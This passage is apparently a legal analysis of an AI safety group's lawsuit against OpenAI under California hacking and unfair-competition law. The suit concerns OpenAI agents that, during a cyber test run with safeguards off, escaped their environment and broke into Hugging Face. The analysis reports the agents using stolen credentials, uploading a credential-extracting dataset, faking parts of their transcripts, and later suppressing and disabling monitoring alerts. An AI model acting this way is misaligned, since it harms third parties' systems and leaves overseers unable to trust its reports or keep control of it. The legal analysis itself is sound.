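"Incentivize" is a fair description of the access ban because it forbids a result and leaves OpenAI to work out how to avoid it. OpenAI could keep testing models without classifiers as long as the agents stayed out of other people's computers. The judge wouldn't have to choose between engineering methods, and the order wouldn't become obsolete when those methods changed.

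But the word "knowingly" weakens the incentive. A company that watches its agents closely will find out about a break-in sooner and must then act or risk contempt, while one that watches less may never find out. The doctrine of willful blindness covers deliberate ignorance but not ordinary poor monitoring, and on the public evidence, OpenAI's failures before the hack look more like poor monitoring. To change development practices directly, Whitmer would need the prohibitions on unfair practices, which are the vaguest parts of the request.

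The order would not bind other AI developers. If LASST won only in San Francisco Superior Court, its legal arguments would have limited force elsewhere, because a California trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, though a published appeals court decision would. Other developers might still pay attention because, according to Constantin, CNBC described this as apparently the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

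Whitmer told WIRED that "existing laws" should hold AI companies accountable for the harm they cause. The request fits that view, because the access ban would mostly require OpenAI to obey a law that already applies to it. An injunction would also let a judge punish violations as contempt, without waiting for a victim to sue or a prosecutor to bring charges.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not immediately respond to ABC News (*AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told WIRED in a statement that the lawsuit was "completely without merit" and that the company had "taken a series of actions in response" to the hack. CNBC received nearly the same statement.

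LASST argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law", according to Law360. Pusateri didn't say in his statement whether OpenAI disputes this claim, LASST's right to sue, the wording of the requested order, or all three. But his mention of the company's actions hints that OpenAI will call an order unnecessary.

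## Whether OpenAI broke California law

LASST's main claim is that OpenAI violated CDAFA, California's anti-hacking law, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that the UCL lets LASST sue over the violation even though the agents never accessed LASST's own computers. Whether OpenAI violated CDAFA depends on what it knew, which is the hardest thing for LASST to prove. LASST also claims that OpenAI treated the public unfairly, and this claim could succeed even if the main one fails.

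OpenAI hasn't publicly set out a legal defense, so its likely arguments have to be inferred from the statutes, older cases and lawyers' comments on the hack.

### What CDAFA forbids

CDAFA is part of California's criminal code. The California Penal Code's *Section 502* (2024) lists 14 offenses in subdivision (c). Going by Bot Mutiny's account of the complaint, LASST accuses OpenAI of three of them:

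- "Knowingly and without permission" accessing a computer or causing someone or something else to access it
- knowingly accessing a computer and, without permission, taking, copying or using data from it
- knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant"

The elements other than "knowingly" look fairly easy to prove. Some federal judges have held that access is "without permission" only if the intruder gets past a technical barrier, so breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough. The agents got past such barriers when they used other people's credentials and extracted more from Hugging Face's servers. Being a Hugging Face customer didn't give OpenAI permission to enter the production systems.

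The data offense also fits, because the agents downloaded private code repositories and users' files. The definition of "computer contaminant" is broader than viruses and includes any instructions designed to transmit information from a computer without the owner's permission. The dataset that an agent uploaded on July 11 to extract credentials probably qualifies.

OpenAI could point out that the data offense covers a person who "accesses" a computer and, unlike the first offense, doesn't mention causing access. That argument would probably fail because, under subdivision (j), a person who causes access "by any means" from one jurisdiction to a computer in another counts as having personally accessed it. "By any means" seems broad enough to include AI agents, though LASST would have to show that the computers were in different jurisdictions. LASST would also still have to prove knowledge.

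CDAFA also exempts what people do at work if it is "reasonably necessary to the performance of their work assignment". OpenAI hasn't publicly raised this exemption, but it could try to. Running ExploitGym was somebody's assignment at OpenAI, but the exemption probably wouldn't help because breaking into Hugging Face wasn't necessary to that assignment.

The criminal penalties range from a $1,000 fine, for a first unauthorized access that causes no injury, to three years in prison, for taking data. LASST isn't seeking any of them. Its case is civil, so it has to show only that a violation is more likely than not, whereas a prosecutor would have to prove one beyond a reasonable doubt.

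### How LASST can sue over someone else's hack

LASST has no claim under CDAFA because it is neither "the owner or lessee" of what the agents hacked. It relies instead on the "unlawful" and "unfair" parts of the UCL's definition of unfair competition, which includes any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". The state's November suit also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

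The leading case on both words is *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1999. The court explained that under the "unlawful" branch, a plaintiff can base a UCL suit on a violation of another law, even if the plaintiff couldn't sue under that law directly. A year earlier, in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores*, the same court had let a private company sue a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors, although private parties had no right to sue under the criminal statute itself. Voters have since tightened the rules on who can bring a UCL case, but plaintiffs can still base UCL claims on criminal statutes.

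OpenAI would probably lose if it argued that the legislature deliberately limited CDAFA suits to owners and lessees and that LASST is trying to get around the limit. *Cel-Tech* offers some support for this argument, because the court said that plaintiffs can't use the UCL to bring a suit that another law bars. But a law doesn't bar a UCL suit merely by not letting the plaintiff sue under it. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court let customers base a UCL suit on a federal banking law even after Congress had repealed the right of private parties to sue under that law. CDAFA's text also helps LASST, since it offers the owner's claim "in addition to any other civil remedy available".

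LASST relies on the list of offenses rather than the owner's right to sue, so it doesn't have to prove that Hugging Face suffered a loss. But it does have to prove its own injury under the UCL.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Under California's Penal Code, acting "knowingly" means knowing the facts that make an act an offense, even if the defendant doesn't know the act is illegal. It therefore matters a great deal whether anyone at OpenAI knew in July that the agents were inside another company's computers, or were about to be, even if no one thought about CDAFA.

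LASST alleges two kinds of knowledge in the complaint Lotz quotes, and the evidence for actual knowledge is the weaker of the two. The switched-off classifiers show that staff knew about a danger, but not that they knew about an intrusion.

The restart on July 7 is better evidence. By then, responders knew that agents had taken control of the Artifactory server, and agents escaped again within hours of the restart. If staff had been practically certain that agents would escape again, a judge might find that they knowingly caused what followed.

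But it's hard to believe that OpenAI expected the agents to get out anyway, since it had rebuilt the server and blocked the known flaw. Perhaps the repair was hasty and a careful team would have waited, but that would be negligence, which CDAFA doesn't punish.

The British law firm Mishcon de Reya gives the reading most favorable to OpenAI in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI meant the test to run in a sealed environment where agents could only fetch software, and nobody told the model to attack Hugging Face. The firm thinks the same acts by a human would probably fall under the federal anti-hacking statute, but it considers the law uncertain here because no individual operator directed the model's acts.

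Mishcon de Reya also notes that the basic hacking offense in Britain's Computer Misuse Act requires intent to secure unauthorized access, which may leave a gap for companies that negligently or recklessly release a system capable of hacking. California's CDAFA is worded differently, but its "knowingly" requirement leaves a similar gap.

Statements in both of the other UCL suits against OpenAI support this reading. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it. In OpenAI's published account, however, its own responders made the connection on July 20. In both versions, OpenAI learned of the break-in after it was over.

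The other statement is more awkward for LASST because its own lawyers signed it. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, Whitmer, Harrow and their co-counsel write that OpenAI "did not discover until days after it happened" that its agents had hacked the platform. That is hard to reconcile with an allegation that officers actually knew about the hack at the time. However, the statement doesn't bind LASST, which isn't a plaintiff in that case, and a company can be willfully blind to something it hasn't discovered.

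OpenAI's internal records could strengthen LASST's case. If someone on the team that noticed disallowed internet access in May also saw agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials around that time, LASST could show that OpenAI had advance warning about this target. The dates on which OpenAI learned of the RubyGems and Australian incidents would also matter, because an incident can help prove what staff knew at the time of the hack only if they already knew about it. The same applies to the dates of the more than 80 losses of control that, according to the Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to his office.

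### Willful blindness

The best-known definition of willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent case the US Supreme Court decided in 2011. Under it, the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The court distinguished this from recklessness, which means knowing about a substantial risk and ignoring it. A California judge isn't bound by this definition when applying a state statute but would probably consider it.

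LASST has some evidence for the first half. By July 7, staff knew that these agents looked for ways out and had found one. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a blog post on who was responsible for the attack, notes that the May 11 paper describing ExploitGym had sixteen authors, including OpenAI researchers. According to the post, the paper documented agents looking for attacks. So the company had some warning of how agents behave on this test before it saw its own agents escape.

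The second half is more difficult for LASST, which would need evidence of something like an instruction not to read the agents' messages, or a decision to stop an investigation because of what it might find. The closest thing in the public record is the on-call staff's advice on June 27 to let the run continue. That looks more like a misjudgment, since the staff had already looked into the alert and identified its source. A week later, OpenAI investigated the outage and found the administrator-level compromise, so it was evidently still willing to look.

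The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. LASST needs to show that OpenAI ignored them, because if the staff merely missed them, OpenAI was only careless. The Attorney General's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" doesn't show that OpenAI foresaw it, since people often fail to foresee what they should have. Foreseeability matters more in a negligence or public nuisance case than under CDAFA.

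Another difficulty is that different people at OpenAI knew different things. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff knew more in June, and the leaders responsible for incident response say they didn't know about the board. California's Civil Code generally treats a company as having notice of whatever its employees learn and ought to pass on. That rule helps LASST attribute each fact to OpenAI, but it doesn't settle whether a court can combine the facts to find that the company knew more than any single employee did.

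Some courts have combined what different employees knew to decide what their company knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury do this to convict the bank of failing to report large cash withdrawals. Other courts have been reluctant to do so when a claim depends on a guilty state of mind. LASST could argue that OpenAI as a whole knew that the agents had found a way to the internet, that they lacked safeguards and that they had used Hugging Face credentials before. Even combined, these facts fall somewhat short of knowledge that agents were going to break into Hugging Face's servers.

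LASST has a plausible case on the public evidence that OpenAI was reckless, but probably not that it acted knowingly. Mishcon de Reya expects the next company in this position to have more trouble claiming ignorance because the Hugging Face hack was so widely publicized. The same applies to OpenAI if its agents break into someone else's computers again.

### Whether an agent's knowledge is OpenAI's

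The agents seem to have known what they were doing. Besides the passages that investigators published in August, LASST quotes an agent that called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to Bot Mutiny. LASST alleges that the agents acted "knowingly". If their knowledge counts as OpenAI's, the dispute about what staff knew hardly matters.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, only a person can be an agent whose knowledge counts as a company's, and a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, OpenAI can be responsible for what its software does, as it can for any other tool. But the software has no knowledge that could count as OpenAI's, so the court must look for knowledge among the people who used it.

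The Singapore Court of Appeal took this approach in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, one company's automated trading program sold at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the program's owner had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. The court examined what the programmer had known and found that he hadn't foreseen the fault. OpenAI's agents wrote out their reasons and recognized that an action was wrong, but the trading program followed fixed rules and could do neither. The decision doesn't bind a California judge, but few senior courts have considered the question.

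LASST's best argument for a different rule is that if only people's knowledge counts, a company can avoid liability under CDAFA by giving more of its work to software and watching it less. OpenAI would probably have been liable if an employee had done what the agents did, and a victim of the hack has no reason to care whether an employee or software did it.

OpenAI could make at least two replies, though it has made neither publicly. First, "knowingly" means the same thing in CDAFA's civil and criminal provisions, so LASST's rule would allow the state to convict a company of a felony even if no human there had the required knowledge. Second, the California legislature has been explicit when it wanted to bind people to software's decisions without human awareness. Its Uniform Electronic Transactions Act provides that programs can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did,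 and CDAFA contains no similar provision.

OpenAI could also point out that some agents faked parts of their transcripts, because courts generally don't attribute an employee's knowledge to an employer whom the employee is working against. This reply would be somewhat risky for OpenAI because it treats the software like a disloyal employee, which is closer to LASST's theory than to the *Restatement*'s. The agents were also trying to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, so it isn't obvious that they were working against the company in the legal sense.

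In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California appeals court held that one business isn't automatically liable under the UCL for another's violations. The plaintiff must show that the defendant personally took part in the practice and had control over it. LASST should be able to show both for OpenAI Group, which launched the agents and could shut them down. This will be harder to show for the OpenAI Foundation, because appointing a company's board doesn't by itself amount to running its security tests.

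No judge has yet ruled that a company "knew" something because its AI model had that information. The outcome on this point is hard to predict, but the traditional rule favors OpenAI.

### AB 316

LASST relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. According to Constantin, LASST argues in its complaint that lawmakers passed the bill after warnings that AI could act outside human control. Bot Mutiny quotes LASST as arguing that OpenAI "is both the developer and deployer of the AI that caused the harm".

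Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". OpenAI clearly developed and used the models, and the law took effect months before the hack.

Few defendants have tried the argument that AB 316 forbids. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for lawmakers, found none who had won with it. It gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline didn't offer. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812.02.

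The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, was thinking mainly of harm to children. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) cites cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. But she didn't limit the bill to chatbots or children, and its definition of AI easily covers an agent that hacks. The final version passed the Assembly 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

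The two business groups opposing the bill, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges would exclude any evidence about how an AI had behaved. The committee replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence in response. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available. The enacted law preserves other affirmative defenses, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence of other people's comparative fault.

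OpenAI could use all three, though it hasn't publicly done so. On causation, it could argue that the hack depended on an unknown flaw in someone else's software. On foreseeability, it could show that its engineers reasonably thought the rebuilt server was safe. On comparative fault, it could blame the people who left working credentials in a public dataset, but comparative fault is mainly a way to divide damages, and LASST isn't asking for any. The foreseeability evidence is probably the most useful because, although CDAFA doesn't require foreseeability, staff who couldn't have foreseen the break-in are unlikely to have known about it.

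AB 316 doesn't help LASST prove that knowledge. The law removes a defense, which is a reason for a defendant to escape liability even though the plaintiff has proved its case. LASST must still prove its case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that it "does not in any way limit the plaintiff's burden of proof". OpenAI can't argue that the agents' choice to attack relieves it of responsibility, but it can still argue that no employee knew about the attack, since LASST has to prove that somebody did.

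LASST might object that these are the same argument, since the agents' autonomy is the reason staff didn't know what the agents were doing. It could quote Krell, who told the committee that under her bill a company or other legal entity would have to answer "if AI is shown to violate the law". Her wording suggests that a company is responsible when its AI violates a law. But a judge who read AB 316 that way would have to ignore the word "knowingly" in CDAFA whenever software did the hacking. Nothing in the committee's analysis suggests that lawmakers intended such a large change, and the analysis is better evidence of what they voted for than one ambiguous phrase from the bill's author.

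An analysis by the California Legislature's staff describes a narrower effect of AB 316 that suits LASST better. Liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs, normally depends on human action, and a defendant can sometimes escape it if an independent cause intervened. AB 316 stops a company from treating its own AI as that independent cause. LASST can therefore cite it if OpenAI argues that the agents' decisions broke the causal link between its test and the hack. This helps LASST with the "causes to be accessed" part of CDAFA but doesn't change the "knowingly" requirement.

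### "Harm to the plaintiff"

AB 316 also may not apply to LASST. The law covers AI that "is alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff", and LASST claims only lost staff time.

LASST can point to the word "alleged", because it does allege that OpenAI's agents harmed it. The law doesn't require physical injury, property damage or a direct attack, and lawmakers could have written such a limit if they wanted one.

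OpenAI could respond, though it hasn't said so publicly, that the agents harmed Hugging Face and that LASST then chose on its own to spend time on the matter. OpenAI could also point to the wording of AB 316, which bars a defendant from claiming that the AI autonomously caused "the harm to the plaintiff". Read literally, the law might still let OpenAI argue that the agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face isn't the plaintiff.

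A judge might well find this too clever, because LASST's claimed harm comes from the hack and the excuse would be the same for both. The law's purpose also favors LASST. But lawmakers were thinking about lawsuits by injured people, and neither Senate analysis covers a plaintiff who sues over someone else's injury.

LASST wouldn't lose much if AB 316 didn't apply. The autonomous AI defense, which the law bars, had no record of success before the law existed, and the *Restatement*'s view of software as an instrument already weighs against it. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* advises companies that deploy AI to vet their vendors, document how they use AI and allocate responsibility in contracts, most of which a careful company would do anyway.

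### The claim that OpenAI acted unfairly

A practice can be "unfair" without breaking another law, so LASST can lose the argument about knowledge and still win on this ground. But California courts don't agree on what "unfair" means.

In *Cel-Tech*, a cellular carrier sold phones below cost to attract subscribers, and companies that sold phones without the service complained that they couldn't compete. The California Supreme Court thought earlier definitions of unfairness were too vague to guide businesses. It held that when one competitor sues another, the conduct is unfair only if it threatens a violation of antitrust law, violates the policy or spirit of such a law, or otherwise significantly harms competition. The court expressly limited this test to such suits. LASST doesn't compete with OpenAI, so the test doesn't govern its claim.

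Lower courts have since used three tests in cases brought by consumers, and the state Supreme Court has acknowledged the disagreement without resolving it:

- The balancing test weighs the harm to victims against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct.
- The tethering test requires a violation of a public policy that the plaintiff can tie to a specific constitutional, statutory or regulatory provision.
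- The third test, which courts borrowed from federal consumer protection law, asks whether the injury was substantial, whether its benefits to consumers or competition outweigh it, and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it.

LASST isn't exactly a consumer either, but a judge would probably start from one of these.

The state's suit makes an argument similar to LASST's claim that OpenAI leaves others to bear its risks. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the public shouldn't have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Mishcon de Reya gives an example of that burden from Hugging Face, whose team tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models. The models' safeguards blocked the team's requests because they contained real attack code, while OpenAI had switched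 off the equivalent safeguards for the attackers.

The balancing test suits LASST best. OpenAI can reasonably say that measuring how well a model hacks is useful to everyone, because developers need to know this to choose the right safeguards. LASST can accept that and still argue that OpenAI could have run the same test in a properly isolated environment, so the benefit of testing doesn't justify the way OpenAI did it. Xinhua reports that OpenAI has since promised more isolated environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Under California's rules of evidence, LASST can't use later precautions to prove that OpenAI was at fault, but it might be able to use them to show that a safer test was possible.

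LASST would find it harder to argue for keeping the safeguards on. OpenAI found afterwards that the setup of its coding product could make attacks on outside systems much rarer, but agents that hold back would give OpenAI a less accurate measure of what the model can do. Isolation has less of this drawback, if any, so LASST would do better to focus on isolation.

Under the tethering test, LASST would probably turn to CDAFA again. The legislature wrote that it wanted to expand protection against unauthorized access to computers, and OpenAI's practices arguably undermined that policy even if nobody acted knowingly. OpenAI could respond, with good reason, that the same legislature chose to forbid only knowing access, and that a judge who found a policy against careless access in CDAFA would be changing that choice. LASST could instead rely on section 1714 of the Civil Code, which makes people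 responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. That section fits the facts much better, but OpenAI would object that this duty is too general to be the specific policy the test requires.

The result under the borrowed federal test is mixed. The injury was substantial, and Hugging Face could not have known to prepare for OpenAI's agents. But somebody had left 14 working credentials in a public dataset, which was avoidable.

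OpenAI could also argue that every company on the internet already pays to defend itself against hackers, and that the July attack exposed weaknesses a criminal might have found. Both points may be true, but neither is a reason to let OpenAI add to those costs.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri made a different argument in response to the state's suit. He said it appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. He also listed what the company has done since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. If other labs run similar tests and their agents also escape, the problem may be harder to prevent than LASST suggests, which would count in OpenAI's favor under the balancing test. But a common practice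 can still be unfair, and a judge could reasonably think that a known, industry-wide problem gave OpenAI more reason to isolate its tests before July 7.

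## Whether the court can grant the order to LASST

Even if LASST proves that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law or treated the public unfairly, a judge would have to decide whether LASST has the right to sue and whether an injunction is the right response. LASST will probably survive an early challenge to its right to sue, but it could lose on that point later, once OpenAI has examined LASST's records. If its right to sue is upheld, LASST has a reasonable chance of winning the ban on knowing unauthorized access and a much smaller chance of winning the bans on unfair practices.

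### Staff time as an injury

Until 2004, anyone could bring a UCL suit for the general public, even someone the defendant had never harmed. Voters ended this with Proposition 64, after complaints that lawyers were suing small businesses without a client or any evidence of harm. To have standing under section 17204 of the Business and Professions Code, a private plaintiff must now have suffered an actual injury ("injury in fact") and lost "money or property" because of the unfair competition.

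LASST hasn't lost money to OpenAI in any ordinary way. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST claims that informing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the hack took "dozens of hours" of staff time away from other projects, and that it has given three briefings. Constantin reports that LASST also claims to have diverted money, which would help its case if it can document the spending.

Writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.*, Justice Evans (2023) held that diverted staff time can be enough to give an organization standing under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The organization must have a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and it must have spent the time responding to a practice it saw as a threat to that mission. Time spent on the UCL lawsuit, or on preparing for it, doesn't count.

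The medical association, which dates from 1856, represents more than 37,000 doctors. In 2010 it learned that the insurer Aetna was threatening to drop doctors from its network for referring patients to doctors outside it. The association's staff investigated the policy, wrote a three-page guide for doctors, dealt with Aetna on doctors' behalf and asked two state regulators to step in. Its general counsel estimated that this work took 200 to 250 hours. The association sued in 2012. The trial judge and the appeals court ruled that it lacked standing, but the Supreme Court reversed.

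Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Ruling Suggests Easier Opportunities to Create Organizational Standing* calls the decision a "blueprint" for other organizations. LASST's lawyers seem to have followed it, since the allegations about diverted hours, other projects and briefings for regulators all have counterparts in the medical association's case.

The number of hours shouldn't be a problem, even though dozens of hours is perhaps a week or two of one person's work, compared with five or six weeks for the medical association. Evans wrote that a plaintiff needs only an "identifiable trifle" of economic loss, and that salaried employees' time has value even though the organization would have paid them anyway. LASST is also far smaller than the medical association, so each lost hour probably matters more to it.

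### Whether the hack threatened LASST's mission

It is harder for LASST to explain how the hack affected it. Evans accepted that an organization can't create an injury by choosing to spend money on a problem that otherwise wouldn't affect it at all. Some of the medical association's members faced losing their place in Aetna's network. LASST spent its reported hours telling people about the hack, and nothing in the press accounts of its complaint suggests that it was helping a victim.

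Aetna had argued that the association's losses were its own choice. Evans replied that it was predictable that doctors would complain to the state's leading medical association and that it would respond. She also doubted that the UCL requires the loss to be foreseeable. OpenAI could easily have predicted that some AI safety group would respond to the hack, though hardly that it would be LASST in particular. LASST had, however, already campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.

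OpenAI's better argument is that LASST lost only time for advocacy. Evans noted in a footnote that one federal appeals court had denied standing to a group when the only threat was to its "pure issue-advocacy", but later treated the question as open. She didn't have to decide that question because the medical association also served its members. LASST's whistleblower fund is a similar service, but the hack didn't obviously make the fund's work harder.

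*Animal Legal Defense Fund v. LT Napa Partners* (2015), which Evans cited with approval, is more helpful to LASST. The fund had campaigned for California's ban on foie gras and found a restaurant still serving it. The fund's staff investigated, gave their findings to the local authorities and spent months trying to persuade them to enforce the ban. A California appeals court accepted this diversion of resources as an economic injury. Briefing regulators about an apparent violation of the anti-hacking law is similar work, although LASST's campaign was shorter and it hadn't campaigned for that law.

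LASST can also argue that advanced AI is its main concern and that the hack turned that concern into an emergency. OpenAI could respond that a group that exists to respond to dangerous AI was doing its normal job and diverted no resources. The appeals court reasoned in much the same way about the medical association, and the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. LASST would still need to name the projects its staff put aside.

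### Work done for the lawsuit

The ban on counting litigation work is a bigger problem for LASST than it was for the medical association, which waited about two years before suing. LASST filed ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the hack, and it is a group of lawyers that looks for cases to bring. OpenAI can suggest that LASST's staff were working toward a lawsuit from the start and gave the briefings along the way.

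That happened in *Two Jinn v. Government Payment Service* (2015), which Evans discussed. A bail agency spent money investigating a company that it accused of providing bail services without a license. An appeals court denied the agency standing because it had investigated to gather evidence for the suit. Much of LASST's research could face the same objection, since anyone reading OpenAI's technical report in late August could have used it equally well for a briefing or a complaint.

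LASST doesn't have to show that all its time was independent of the lawsuit, because Evans found it enough that "some or all" of the medical association's time was. Time spent presenting the briefings would probably qualify unless LASST gave them merely to create standing. OpenAI can demand the emails, calendars and drafts that would show when LASST decided to sue and why it gave the briefings. A message from July proposing a few briefings to satisfy *Aetna* would badly damage LASST's argument for standing.

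Aetna and the US Chamber of Commerce, which supported it, had warned about that tactic, predicting that a lawyer could found a group with a vague purpose, have it write a few letters and then sue almost anyone. Evans answered that an isolated "brief stint of advocacy", unconnected to an earlier mission, might well not be enough. LASST's three briefings in ten weeks were a brief effort. But Tyler Whitmer founded LASST two years before the hack, and its work on OpenAI's restructuring, COVID-19 litigation and whistleblowers has a purpose apart from a UCL suit, so it isn't the sham organization that Aetna described.

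### The change in federal law since 2023

Evans relied partly on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which the US Supreme Court let a fair housing group sue over racial discrimination that had drained its resources. That court has since narrowed *Havens*. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), it denied standing to medical groups that opposed wider access to an abortion drug and had spent money on studies and public education. The court explained that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning against the defendant. The fair housing group was different because the discrimination had directly interfered with its counseling.

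LASST would probably fail that test, which is a good reason to be in state court. A San Francisco judge has to follow the California Supreme Court on what the UCL means, and *Aetna* remains that court's ruling on the subject. OpenAI could still ask an appeals court, and eventually the California Supreme Court, to reconsider the question. It would have a serious argument, because Proposition 64 expressly borrowed the injury requirement from federal constitutional law. LASST could respond that the voters borrowed federal law as it stood in 2004, and that Evans also relied on California cases.

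OpenAI can challenge LASST's standing early through a demurrer, a motion to reject a complaint as legally insufficient even if its facts are true. At that stage the judge has to accept LASST's account of its lost hours, so LASST should survive if it has also alleged that the work was separate from the lawsuit. Summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence to decide whether the case needs a trial, is riskier for LASST. The medical association survived that stage with its general counsel's estimate of the hours, even though another employee had testified that the cost figures weren't available. It still had to prove its loss at trial, as LASST would.

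### What sections 17202 and 17203 allow

Section 17203 lets a court issue an injunction against anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and make any orders necessary to prevent it. The statute uses the word "may," so a judge who finds a violation can still decline to issue an injunction.

LASST wants to protect other people's computers, so OpenAI might argue that it is suing on behalf of others, which under section 17203 requires the procedures for a class action. The California Supreme Court largely answered this argument in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), concluding that a plaintiff with its own standing can, without bringing a class action, ask for an injunction that mainly benefits the public. In *Aetna*, the two sides disagreed about whether the medical association was asking for this kind of injunction. Evans left the question open because it was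 separate from standing, the only ground on which the lower courts had ruled. LASST's request seems to fit *McGill*, since the injunction would protect anyone with a computer that an agent might reach.

LASST also doesn't have to show that an injunction would make up for its lost hours. A plaintiff in federal court must show that the requested order would probably remedy its injury, but Evans noted that Proposition 64 didn't add this requirement to the UCL.

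Another possible obstacle is that CDAFA is a criminal law. California's Civil Code generally forbids injunctions that enforce criminal laws. If judges could issue such injunctions freely, they could punish crimes as contempt without the jury a criminal defendant would normally have. Section 17202 makes an exception for unfair competition cases, in which a court can grant an injunction "to enforce a penalty, forfeiture, or penal law". Under this exception, a judge can forbid future violations of CDAFA but cannot convict OpenAI of past ones.

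### Whether it is likely to happen again

A court can't use an injunction to punish OpenAI for what happened in July. California judges refuse an injunction if, at the time of the decision, there is no reasonable probability that the defendant will repeat its conduct. This rule also applies to UCL cases. In *Madrid v. Perot Systems* (2005), a plaintiff accused a consulting company of helping energy traders manipulate California's electricity market. An appeals court rejected the request for an injunction because the plaintiff hadn't shown a threat of continuing misconduct.

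Lawyers have been cautious about cases that depend entirely on future danger. In Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers answered "not so fast" when asked whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe before it happens. Whitmer and Jason Harrow, who represent LASST, are more optimistic, as is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. All three signed the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint, which asks a court to stop five companies' AI development and relies heavily on executives' own predictions of disaster. The skeptics' objection applies less to LASST's case because the harm it wants to prevent has already happened once, so the judge would only have to predict that it will happen again.

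According to Constantin, LASST argues that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless the court steps in. The RubyGems and Australian incidents in its complaint predate OpenAI's changes, but LASST could use better evidence that has appeared since it sued, because a judge considers the risk at the time of the decision. Boone writes that in October, OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

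The California Attorney General describes the attacks as a "continuing threat" to any computer connected to the internet. He also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office details of all the incidents it knows about. Another plaintiff's accusations aren't evidence, so LASST would need the records behind them. OpenAI admitted to the state that there were more than 80 losses of control, which would be much more useful to LASST with dates and descriptions. If most of them came before August or stayed inside OpenAI's systems, they would add little.

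OpenAI answers that it has strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for recognizing when agents act against its instructions or goals. Courts are wary of defendants who stop when they get sued and could start again once the case is over. In *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), the US Supreme Court said courts should consider whether the defendant sincerely intends to comply, how effectively it has stopped, and what kind of violation it committed. The Court upheld a trial judge's refusal to issue an injunction against a man who had given up his illegal seats on competing companies' boards after the government sued.

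OpenAI stopped using the research model in July and published its technical report in August, before LASST sued. That makes those steps more convincing than changes it made in response to the case. But giving up a board seat ends the problem, whereas OpenAI intends to keep building more capable models and will have to test them. OpenAI has also called misaligned behavior a problem for the whole industry, so it would be awkward for it to argue that the problem won't recur at OpenAI, unless it can show that its test environments now contain the agents even when they misbehave.

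The word "knowingly" complicates this, because evidence that agents keep escaping shows only that accidents are likely. A judge could believe that OpenAI's agents will hack someone else within a year and still doubt that OpenAI will do it knowingly.

LASST has a good response if it has already proved that the July hack was a knowing violation, because the judge would then have found that OpenAI either knew what was happening or deliberately avoided finding out. A company that did so once might do it again, particularly under pressure to release models quickly. If OpenAI also continued tests of the same kind, a judge could reasonably conclude that it was likely to happen again. If LASST won only on unfairness, its case for the access ban would be weaker, and it would need the judge to address the unfair testing practices directly.

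### The test for a preliminary injunction

If LASST asked for an injunction before trial, the judge would apply the test from *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), in which a county wanted to stop a waste disposal company from violating its zoning rules. The California Supreme Court told judges to weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial and the harm to each side in the meantime. The stronger the plaintiff's case, the less harm it has to show, and vice versa, but the judge can't issue the injunction if the plaintiff has no real possibility of winning.

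LASST's chances at trial are modest. It would have to show that it is likely to prove both its own injury and OpenAI's knowledge, and the public evidence leaves OpenAI's knowledge in doubt.

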